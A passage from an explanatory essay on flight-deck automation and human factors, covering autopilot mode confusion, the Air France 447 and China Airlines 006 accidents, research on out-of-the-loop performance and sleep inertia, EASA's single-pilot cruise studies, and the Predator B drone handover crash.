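This support is weaker than it looks. Pilots may not recognise their own complacency or want to admit it. The cause they gave most often was a system malfunction, in 63 per cent of surprises, but De Boer and Dekker reinterpreted this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are so reliable. The percentages are also hard to compare. Pilots mentioned excessive trust or complacency 38 times, which the paper gives as 12 per cent, a share of all 315 causes named. It is 21 per cent of the 180 surprises,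 which must be the base used for the malfunction figure. The paper gives 19 per cent for lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. If that is also a share of surprises, lack of knowledge was about as common as excessive trust or complacency.

### Call-outs

Many airlines require pilots to read mode changes aloud. In the Brazilian survey, 35 per cent of pilots chose monitoring the annunciation and calling out changes as the best remedy, although their preference is only weak evidence that the practice works. Call-outs give one pilot a reason to look at the annunciation and the other a chance to object. But pilots cannot announce a change they have not seen. Björklund and colleagues found that crews relied little on the annunciation and kept track of the autopilot in various other ways.

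Announcing every mode change would also mean about 35 call-outs in an hour like the one studied, many of them during the approach, when the crew is busiest. Reading a false or unexpected label aloud is no better than looking at it if the pilot does not know what it implies. Call-outs would probably help more if pilots also said what they expected the aircraft to do next, because the other pilot could then hear a wrong expectation.

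### Better displays and simpler modes

Designers can move mode information to where pilots already look. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) tested a green border around the speed, altitude or other value that a mode change affects. Pilots looked at the display more often and reported a lower workload. One weakness is that the border shows when the automation is controlling a value, so it would disappear if the automation stopped controlling speed. Sarter and Woods found that people are bad at noticing when an indication disappears. When they removed the descent path indication in their simulator by switching off its signal, some pilots took several minutes to notice while looking directly at the display.

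Other displays show where the aircraft is going. Boeing's vertical situation display, described in *User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2022), shows the flight path from the side. It was meant mainly to prevent crashes into terrain, but a side view can also help a pilot see that the aircraft will miss an altitude without working this out from the name of a mode.

A sound or vibration can reach a pilot who is looking elsewhere. In a simulator experiment by Sklar and Sarter (1999), pilots noticed unexpected mode changes more often and more quickly when they felt a vibration on the wrist than when they had only the usual display. The vibration did not disrupt their other visual tasks. But with dozens of changes an hour, a cue for every one would become a nuisance. It makes more sense to reserve cues for uncommanded changes that remove a protection or end automatic speed control.

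Boeing's thrust levers give some feedback by moving when the autothrottle changes the thrust, whereas Airbus's stay still. The movement helps only if it is unexpected. At Amsterdam, the levers moved back to idle just when the crew wanted less thrust, so the movement was what they expected. Xu says there is too little accident data to decide which company's approach to the cockpit is safer overall.

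Reducing the number of modes would address the problem closer to its source, and results from Mauro and colleagues suggest it would improve pilots' understanding. It is also the slowest remedy. Xu explains that manufacturers keep old modes because changing them would make new aircraft less compatible with existing ones, raise training costs and create certification risks. Airlines also fly aircraft for decades, so most pilots would still be using the old design years after new models had a simpler one. This is partly why Mumaw and colleagues at Boeing began with training material that explained why each mode exists and when to use it.

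## Sudden return of control to the pilot

Pilots can easily miss a few changed letters on a mode display, but they rarely miss an autopilot disconnection, because it sets off a loud alarm. But the alarm may be their first sign of a problem that the autopilot has been correcting for some time. An autopilot can also disconnect because a sensor has failed, and the same failure may remove information and protections that the pilot now needs.

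### How an autopilot hides a growing problem

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its right outer engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right and tended to lower the right wing. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing panels that control roll, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

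The autopilot held the aircraft's course and altitude while the captain concentrated on the engine and the falling airspeed. The first officer then noticed a slight bank to the right, which suggests the autopilot was running out of roll control. When the speed fell below 240 knots, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud.

The three attitude displays, which show whether the aircraft is level, all turned the same way. The first officer concluded that both pilots' displays had failed, although three matching displays were more likely to be right. The captain regained control at 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and the horizon was visible. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments,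 and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

This is the camouflage that Bainbridge described, and it can be written as:

**disturbance the pilot sees = total disturbance − autopilot's correction**

When an autopilot that has been holding the ailerons against a disturbance disconnects, its correction disappears and the pilot suddenly has to counter the whole disturbance. A correction made with the stabiliser causes the opposite problem because it remains after the autopilot disconnects, as it did at Nagoya. In both cases, the position of the controls is a better indication of the correction than the motion of the aircraft.

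### Air France 447

An autopilot that loses a sensor may give no warning. On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The times and figures below come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

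An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. Ice crystals probably blocked them faster than their heaters could clear them, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers no longer had enough speed readings that agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust.

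The same fault changed the control law, the rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The aircraft went from normal law, which includes Airbus's usual stall protection, to a version of "alternate law" without it. The stick now moved the control surfaces directly in roll, which was unfamiliar to the pilots, while the aircraft handled almost as before in pitch.

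| Time | Seconds since disconnection | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | 35,000 | The autopilot disconnects and one co-pilot takes control |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | Climbing | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | About 37,000 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | About 37,500 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
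| 2:11:06 | About 61 | Near 38,000 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | About 35,000 | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops soon after |
| 2:12:02 | 117 | About 31,500 | The co-pilots say they have no valid displays |
| 2:13:32 | 207 | About 10,000 | The aircraft is still falling, with its nose up |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | 0 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right just as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying corrected the roll with large side-to-side movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach only by losing speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

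The other co-pilot also used the central message display to try to work out what had failed. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust and the change of control law. None showed that the measured speeds disagreed, although several computers had detected this. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The co-pilot then switched the right-hand display to another speed source just before the original source recovered, which accidentally prolonged the false reading.

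The flight director also created a mode problem. Its steering bars disappeared when the speeds failed and came back automatically when two of the speeds agreed again. By then its vertical mode had changed from holding the cruising altitude to holding a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot announced the change. The bars reappeared four seconds before the stall warning began and indicated a slightly higher nose position. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them, perhaps believing they would return the aircraft to its cruising level.

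When the warning began, the pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls, and so can feel the loss of speed. The A330 in this control law did not provide that cue and could stall with nobody touching the stick. The flight control computers also moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight.

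### The stall warning that stopped

The false speed readings interfered with the stall warning at the start and end of the sequence. The angle of attack that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number. In the first few seconds, the warning sounded twice, very briefly. It should have lasted longer, but the blocked probes made the aircraft appear to be flying slowly, which raised the trigger angle to about 10 degrees and silenced the warning. The crew may therefore have taken it for a false alarm.

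The later continuous warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped because the software switched it off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Airflow at that speed may be too weak for the angle-of-attack sensors, so the computers treated their readings as invalid. This rule prevented false alarms, but the aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and at that angle the probes measured very low speeds.

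From then on, the warning sounded when the situation improved. At about 2:12:17, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The measured speed rose, the sensor readings became valid and the warning came back. It restarted ten times in all before the end of the flight. On at least two of those occasions, the pilot flying apparently responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

The BEA judged that it was probably too late by then to recover the aircraft, so the 60-knot rule may not have changed the outcome. But the rule made things harder for the captain, who entered the cockpit just before the continuous warning stopped. He had not seen the climb and had to work out what was happening from two colleagues who didn't understand it either.

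### The time budget

The flight lasted four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, but the crew had much less time to save it. The BEA judged that by about 2:12, roughly two minutes after the disconnection, only an extremely determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered. To avoid the stall, the pilots had about 46 seconds before the continuous warning began and a few seconds after.

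At Amsterdam and San Francisco, most of the available time had passed before the crews noticed a problem. In this case, the crew noticed within a second or two, and lowering the nose would have taken only a few seconds more. They had almost all of the available time to understand what was happening, but it was not enough.

The pilot's first actions also reduced the time available. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with little change in pitch or altitude. All the speed displays were correct again about a minute after the disconnection. If the pilots had kept the wings level and held a suitable pitch and thrust, they could probably have waited out the fault without diagnosing it.

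The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to set a known pitch angle and thrust from memory, then look for the cause. Bainbridge recommended drilled responses of this kind to gain time. Both co-pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude and without the long list of messages. Air France's version also required the immediate actions only if the fault "dangerously affected" the flight, which pilots tended to associate with flying near the ground.

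### Earlier and later cases

The BEA examined 13 earlier events in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and every crew later got the autopilot back. The evidence did not show any crew carrying out the memory actions. The stall warning sounded in nine of the events, and many pilots who heard it thought it was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

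These crews stayed safe mainly because they kept the aircraft close to its normal attitude or descended. Their success made the risk look smaller. The BEA found that Airbus, Air France and the regulators had relied on the procedure to control the risk and had not recognised that crews repeatedly failed to use it.

In 2003, after at least two probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots first pulled the nose up, as the Air France pilot did. One pulled the stick back as far as it would go. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose firmly down and stayed within 600 feet of their altitude. The Air France pilot kept pulling, and the BEA could not determine why. Its possible reasons include attention fixed on the roll, an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, and a belief that the aircraft was flying too fast.

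The pattern recurred in December 2014, when an AirAsia A320 crashed into the Java Sea with 162 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2015) found that the crew had been dealing with a repeated fault in the rudder system when the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the aircraft lost its stall protection. Neither pilot moved a sidestick for nine seconds, while the aircraft rolled to 54 degrees. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The speed sensors were working, so this kind of accident can happen without false speed readings.

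Responsibility for the Air France crash is still in dispute. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 acquittal and found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Both said they would appeal. According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court thought earlier action on known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training, could have prevented the crash.

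There was certainly time to act on the probes. Air France had begun replacing them with a newer model and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had decided not to require the change. The BEA, which does not assign blame, included the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall in the sequence of events that led to the accident. Its explanation for those failures relied heavily on training and cockpit design, which supports much of the court's reasoning but not the word "solely".

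### Experiments on being out of the loop

Bainbridge had argued that people who only watch a process lack an up-to-date picture of it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task in which a computer gave advice, made the decisions itself, or did something in between. When the computer failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had been working by hand. They had perceived the relevant information about as well but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

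A follow-up by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested thirty people on a control task split into stages such as monitoring, choosing an option and carrying it out. Automating the last stage, as an autopilot does, helped most while everything worked but made recovery worse when the automation failed.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments on automation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance, but it reduced people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them.

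Many of these experiments used people with little experience of the task, so the effect may not be the same size in professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the same trade-off. Expertise, teamwork and better displays may protect people from some of the effect. The Air France pilots were professionals too, but the autopilot had been countering the turbulence for them, and they had to adapt at once to an aircraft that handled differently.

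### Which skills fade

Long-haul pilots get little practice at flying by hand. In the 30 days before the accident, the Air France co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing. The other co-pilot had flown the outward leg to Rio to meet the airline's requirement for recent experience. Neither had any training in flying by hand at high altitude.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who fly far fewer approaches, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The study was not randomised, and the two groups flew different aircraft and may have differed in other ways, but lack of practice is the most natural explanation.

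In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their aircraft control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising failed instruments.

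The two studies are compatible if, without practice, hand-flying gets less precise but remains adequate, while the thinking that goes with it deteriorates more seriously. The pilots of Air France 447 needed both skills. The pilot flying handled the aircraft too roughly for cruise altitude, where the air is thin and the A330 was only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack away from its stall warning. The pilots also had to realise that a climb of thousands of feet per minute could not last, and that the speed displays had recovered.

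### Startle and surprise

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes startle from surprise. Startle is a fast, involuntary response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they observe, and it can last until they find a new explanation. In the Air France case, startle may explain the first sharp pull. Surprise better explains the following minutes, in which the pilots failed to find one explanation for the speeds, the messages and the stall warning.

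The skills pilots learn in emergency training can depend on their expecting the emergency. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots problems such as stalls and engine failures. The pilots responded almost exactly as taught when the problems came as they did in routine training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot when the same problems came unexpectedly.

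Landman and colleagues found a similar effect in another 2017 study, *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a simulated stall once when they expected it and once when they did not, and they followed the recovery steps less well when surprised. Both studies probably understate the effect, because people in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong and that they are in no physical danger.

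### Changing how the automation lets go

Early warning suits cases like China Airlines 006, where the autopilot compensated for the failed engine for some time before the captain disconnected it. A display showing how much control the autopilot was using, or an alert as it approached its limit, could have prompted the captain to apply rudder first. This is the FAA's "bark before bite" principle. Such a warning would have helped little on Air France 447, where the first speed readings failed within about a second.

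Telling the crew what has happened is a more useful change when a sensor fails. The BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for the condition the computers had detected. It also asked for reviews of the 60-knot rule and the flight director's automatic return, and suggested that the steering bars either disappear or give suitable commands during a stall warning. The BEA based these proposals on its analysis of one accident and similar incidents, and had not tested them with crews. The reasoning behind them is still strong, because each would remove a misleading cue or supply missing information.

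Automation could also withdraw gradually. After losing the speeds, an autopilot could hold the wings level and keep a safe pitch and thrust while the crew worked out the problem, roughly as a pilot would under the memory procedure. But it must not keep using the failed data. In two of the 13 earlier events, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds agreed but were both wrong. In 2010, EASA told crews not to re-engage it until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds, because it might otherwise pitch the aircraft dangerously. Some medical devices withdraw in stages or switch smoothly between controllers, as a later section describes.

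Another option is to supply a speed from a source other than the pitot probes. Airbus's back-up speed scale uses the angle of attack to show whether the aircraft is flying too fast or too slowly. Airbus tells crews not to use the original version above 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped at 35,000 feet. The Boeing 787 can calculate a substitute airspeed from the angle of attack and other data. A back-up like this prevents more than a better warning does, because the pilots and the automation both keep a usable speed. However, it depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which can also fail.

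### Training for the unexpected

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had two small groups of pilots practise dealing with control problems in a simulator. One group practised in varied, unpredictable scenarios and the other in fixed, predictable ones. When both groups later faced a surprise, the first group applied what they had learned better. The study was too small to show how much unpredictable training would reduce accidents, and it did not test whether the benefit lasts for months. But varying the scenarios in simulator sessions that airlines already run adds little expense.

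Short periods of manual control can also improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers perform several flight-related tasks at once, with one of them automated. After controlling that task manually for ten minutes, the volunteers detected more of the automation's later failures. This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators regularly work manually, although a laboratory task is much simpler than flying an airliner.

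Regular hand-flying on ordinary departures and approaches should help pilots keep the precision that Haslbeck and Hoermann measured, but it does little to prepare them for losing the autopilot in cruise. One extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots on approach but about 25 in cruise, so pilots who learn about stalls at low altitude get the wrong sense of how close a stall is in cruise. They can rarely practise hand-flying at cruising height, because aircraft there fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically and the rules for that airspace rely on automatic altitude control.

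The remaining option is to train pilots in simulators. After the Air France 447 accident, the airline added sessions on unreliable airspeed that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. Since 2019, the FAA has required US airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls. This training requires accurate data on how an aircraft behaves beyond the stall, but manufacturers gather little of it in flight tests. The BEA's simulation of Air France 447 stopped three seconds after the continuous stall warning began because the aircraft was then outside the range the model covered.

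## Handover between pilots and between control stations

Pilots on long flights routinely swap places, usually when little is happening, but the captain of Air France 447 returned from a rest break during an emergency. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed operations in which a pilot who was asleep a few minutes earlier may have to take over in an emergency.

### What the next person needs to know

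A person taking over needs to know the state of the aircraft, which modes are active and armed, what has changed recently, and who will do what. Cockpit displays show the aircraft's state and modes fairly well. They show much less of the recent history and nothing about how the pilots have agreed to divide the work, so the pilots have to tell each other these things. At Nagoya, for example, the captain may not have known that the autopilots were engaged.

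Pilots exchange this information in a transition briefing. Zon and Roelen (2025) point out in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that European rules leave the briefing's content largely to airlines. When one pilot of a two-person crew naps, the guidance calls for an "appropriate" briefing afterwards but does not list what it should contain. There is no guidance on the briefing for long flights with extra pilots, who take turns to rest.

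### One pilot flying, one asleep

The manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for part of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that some long flights could carry fewer pilots. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether such flights could be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. Zon and Roelen's report gives the researchers' overall assessment.

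Pilots may already nap during a flight under a procedure called controlled rest. It lasts at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery in which the pilot may not take control. The proposed solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes. In the researchers' version, the 150 minutes included waking up, recovering and being briefed, leaving up to about 130 minutes for sleep.

A planned solo segment could begin only if the autopilot was engaged and the pilots expected no failure, bad weather or airspace problem that would require them both. They would first review the aircraft's status, the route ahead, what to do in an emergency and the state they expected the aircraft to be in at the end of the segment. After waking, the resting pilot would take time to wake up fully, use the displays to catch up without disturbing the pilot flying, and then hear what had happened. The two would then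 agree on who does what.

An unplanned return follows the same steps, but the crew may have to shorten or skip some of them. The pilot flying has to deal with the problem and also explain it. The time before the crew is complete again is roughly:

**time to wake and return + recovery from sleep + briefing**

In an emergency like Air France 447's, which left about two minutes at most, the pilot flying would effectively be alone while the other pilot slept. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, so the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask within about 15 seconds.

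Something as ordinary as needing the toilet could also cut a segment short. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand the aircraft to someone who had just woken up.

### Sleep inertia

Sleep inertia is reduced alertness and performance just after waking. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), written for the EASA project, reviews 70 studies, 45 of which measured how long it lasts. The measured durations ranged from zero to 35 minutes. In two similar experiments with one-hour naps at night, response speed on a memory task took 9 to 15 minutes to recover in one and 24 minutes in the other. Logical reasoning took 27 minutes to recover.

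All but two of the 70 studies took place in laboratories, and most used healthy volunteers rather than people doing their own jobs. In a 2024 review, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon call any extrapolation to pilots' performance hypothetical. They also note that waking from deep sleep can worsen sleep inertia. A longer rest gives the pilot more chance to reach deep sleep, so experience with 45-minute naps may not apply to solo segments.

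### Two simulator experiments

The researchers tested the idea in two simulators.

| | A320 experiment | A350 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 5 (10 pilots) | 9 (18 pilots) |
| Resting pilot | First officer, asleep in the cockpit seat | Captain, awake outside the simulator |
| Emergency | Engine fire | A sick passenger in one flight, two hydraulic failures in another |
| Time set aside for recovery | 20 minutes after a planned rest | 15 minutes from the call to return |

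*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the A320 experiment. Three crews had their solo segment interrupted after 67 minutes because the destination airport closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the segment and faced the same fire 40 minutes later.

The interrupted crews pressed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 for the others, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. They cleared the warning after 6.1 minutes, compared with 2.3, but this step is not urgent and one slow crew accounted for much of the difference. The researchers found no adverse effect of sleep inertia on how quickly the crews dealt with the fire.

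This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The samples were too small for statistical tests. The two interrupted pilots with usable sleep recordings had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep. One of the three interrupted resting pilots felt unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs, and that crew's times are poor evidence of how well a newly woken pilot performs.

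The interrupted crews said it was hard to come together as a team again, partly because one pilot had just woken up and had been out of the loop for so long. After the airport closed, one captain worked more slowly to give the first officer time to wake up.

The pilots flying alone also had trouble staying alert. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had started at three in the morning after a short night and could not have coffee, so flying alone was not the only cause. But in a real emergency, a drowsy pilot could have to brief a colleague who is still groggy.

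*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the A350 experiment, in which the pilots had harder decisions to make. On one flight, the cabin crew called four times about a passenger whose condition worsened, improved and then became critical. Four of the nine pilots flying called the captain back after the first or second call. The other five waited until the last call, when they had to divert. Those who called the captain back early generally had less work to do alone.

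One pilot who waited chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that its airport had closed. Explaining the decision to the captain exposed the mistake, so a briefing can catch errors as well as pass on information. In the hydraulic scenario, most captains found it easy to see from the displays what had failed, but some said they could not see what their colleague had already done about it.

Neither experiment tested the hardest case, in which a pilot woken from deep sleep has to help decide where to land a damaged aircraft. Pilots slept only in the A320 experiment, which used a well-practised emergency instead of the difficult decisions given to the A350 crews. Neither experiment had a comparison crew fly the same scenario with both pilots at the controls throughout, so the results cannot show whether solo segments are as safe as normal flying.

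### The recovery rule

During the 15-minute recovery period, the A350 captains were allowed to watch and listen but not to act or take part in decisions. Five of the nine broke this rule in the passenger scenario and six in the hydraulic one, for instance by calculating landing distances or joining in the choice of airport. They had not slept, which probably made waiting seem pointless. But the A320 pilots, who had a real chance to sleep, also called a fixed wait without interaction artificial. A captain may find it hard to sit and watch while responsible for the flight.

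Waiting also has drawbacks. One A350 first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part in the decision, which moved the aircraft further from airports in Britain. In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying started a diversion without waiting for the captain to recover, and in four of those the crew later chose a different airport. A strict rule therefore either delays a decision or leaves it to one person.

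Some pilots wanted to judge for themselves when they were ready after waking. This is risky because, in the studies that Fischer and colleagues reviewed, people's sense of their own alertness did not clearly match their measured performance. Zon and Roelen instead call for guidelines on which information and decisions a newly woken pilot can safely handle. This is more realistic than a complete ban, and their assessment assumes that the pilot flying may ask a sleepy colleague to help fight a fire. But the guidelines would be hard to write, because the studies disagree about which tasks sleep inertia affects most.

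### The dispute over solo segments

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that solo segments are as safe as normal two-pilot flying. Besides sleep inertia, their main concerns were the loss of cross-checks between pilots and the difficulty of detecting that the pilot flying has become incapacitated. In an older simulator study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. If a cabin crew member checked on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, up to 15 minutes could pass before anyone noticed and could wake the other pilot. Emergency landing systems, covered in a later section, could provide a backup.

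The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long periods of cruise, given further aircraft systems, new procedures and training. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the companies consulted. The experiments give their case some support. In the passenger scenario, most pilots flying alone reported a low mental workload, and in the hydraulic scenario all nine switched off the correct pumps. Regulators also already accept one pilot flying while the other sleeps during controlled rest, though for a shorter time.

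However, the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems they planned for monitoring pilots and supporting briefings. The researchers therefore could not judge how well these systems would work. They concluded that the case is unproven, not that solo segments are certain to be more dangerous.

The economic case also depends on limits to pilots' working hours. Zon and Roelen assumed these limits would stay the same and expected no benefit. If regulators let two pilots fly for longer because each could sleep during the flight, airlines might save money, but a crew that had to cut short a rest might no longer be allowed to reach its destination. Pilots in the A350 experiment feared that this would make them reluctant to wake a colleague, even though calling early kept their workload down.

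Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, want two pilots at the controls throughout the flight. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) set out much of the argument in a medical paper hosted by the US pilots' union ALPA. They argue that solo segments would require a new way of assessing medical risk, because a second pilot is a main safeguard against incapacitation. They add that monitoring devices are unreliable, that data from flights with extra pilots cannot predict the effects of boredom and sleep inertia in solo segments, and that the pilot flying may need the toilet. These objections closely match the EASA study's findings, but the two sources are not independent because Simons worked on both.

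*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives US accident figures for pilot incapacitation in the 1980s. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, all on single-pilot flights, with 32 deaths. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. The risk during a solo segment would fall between the two, because the second pilot is on board but needs time to take over.

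EASA accepted that equivalent safety had not been demonstrated. It focused its rulemaking on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots at the controls, an approach reflected in its 2025 safety plan. This technology would reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness. EASA will consider flying with fewer pilots only if experience shows that the technology improves safety. This order is sensible because a second pilot can catch what a monitoring system misses while its developers learn how often it fails.

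### The Predator B crash near Nogales

Handover can also fail when the same pilot stays in charge but moves to another set of controls. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border at night. Its pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, sat at one of two nearly identical consoles on the ground. A Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

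Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft, as the NTSB explains in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel on | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Fuel off, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

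The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle. This was harmless until control of the aircraft passed to that console, when the middle position became the command to shut off the fuel.

The pilot took over from a colleague at 3 a.m. after a briefing the pilot described as normal. Soon afterwards, the pilot's console froze. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot was in a hurry and transferred control to the camera console without using the checklist or matching the levers, and the engine stopped.

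The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's main screen did not show the engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. A technician heard the tone but thought it meant the loss of a satellite link. The pilot believed the second console had frozen too, and the technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would follow its programme for a lost connection. This programme required a climb to 15,000 feet, which the aircraft could not make without engine power.

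An instructor who arrived soon afterwards noticed that the levers were in the wrong positions, but the aircraft was already too low for the ground station to reach it. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB found that the console had been working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the problem had been clear.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control room. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and was allowed to fly it only with an instructor present. Most of the pilot's drone experience was on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match. According to the training records, the pilot had also not completed the module on in-flight handover.

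The design made the mistake easy to make, and it had happened before. In 2004, the engine of a similar drone flown for the US Coast Guard stopped after its crew switched operating positions, but they restarted it.

### Checking that the settings match

Following the checklist would have prevented the crash, because the pilot would have compared the two consoles before the transfer and moved the second console's lever forward. The checklist also called for a pilot at each console, so that the second pilot could notice a lever in the wrong place. But consoles usually freeze without warning, and pilots are most likely to skip a checklist when that happens.

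After the crash, designers proposed making the system do the comparison and block the transfer if any of the levers disagreed:

**allow transfer only if each flight control on the new console matches its setting on the old one**

This change is better than relying on the checklist alone, because a pilot who forgets to match the levers keeps control at the old console and can correct the mistake. When the NTSB published its recommendations in October 2007, it had not received enough detail to judge whether the change worked. It asked for modifications that would prevent accidental engine shutdowns.

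An automatic check has to work even when the old console has failed. If the system reads the lever positions from a frozen console, it may compare the new settings with outdated ones or block a transfer that the pilot urgently needs. A safer design would compare the new console's levers with the last settings the aircraft received, and show the pilot which lever to move. The pilot could then correct a fuel lever in a second or two instead of working out why the engine had stopped.

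## Systems that take over from the pilot in an emergency

When a pilot flying alone collapses, there is no second pilot to take control. In 2024 the pilot of a King Air C90A died of a cardiac arrest in flight and, as AIN reported in 2026, a passenger landed the aircraft safely. Few passengers could do that, so some aircraft now have automation that takes control when there are signs that the pilot cannot act.

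Such a system can take over from a pilot who is able to fly, or fail to take over from one who is not. MCAS, which trimmed against pilots who were flying normally, shows how dangerous an unwanted intervention can be. Making a system quicker to act reduces one error and increases the other. In principle, it should take over when:

**chance that the pilot cannot act × harm if nobody acts > chance that the pilot can act × harm of an unneeded takeover**

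The chances are hard to estimate because the systems described here rely on indirect signs and do not measure whether the pilot is conscious.

### How Garmin's Autoland works

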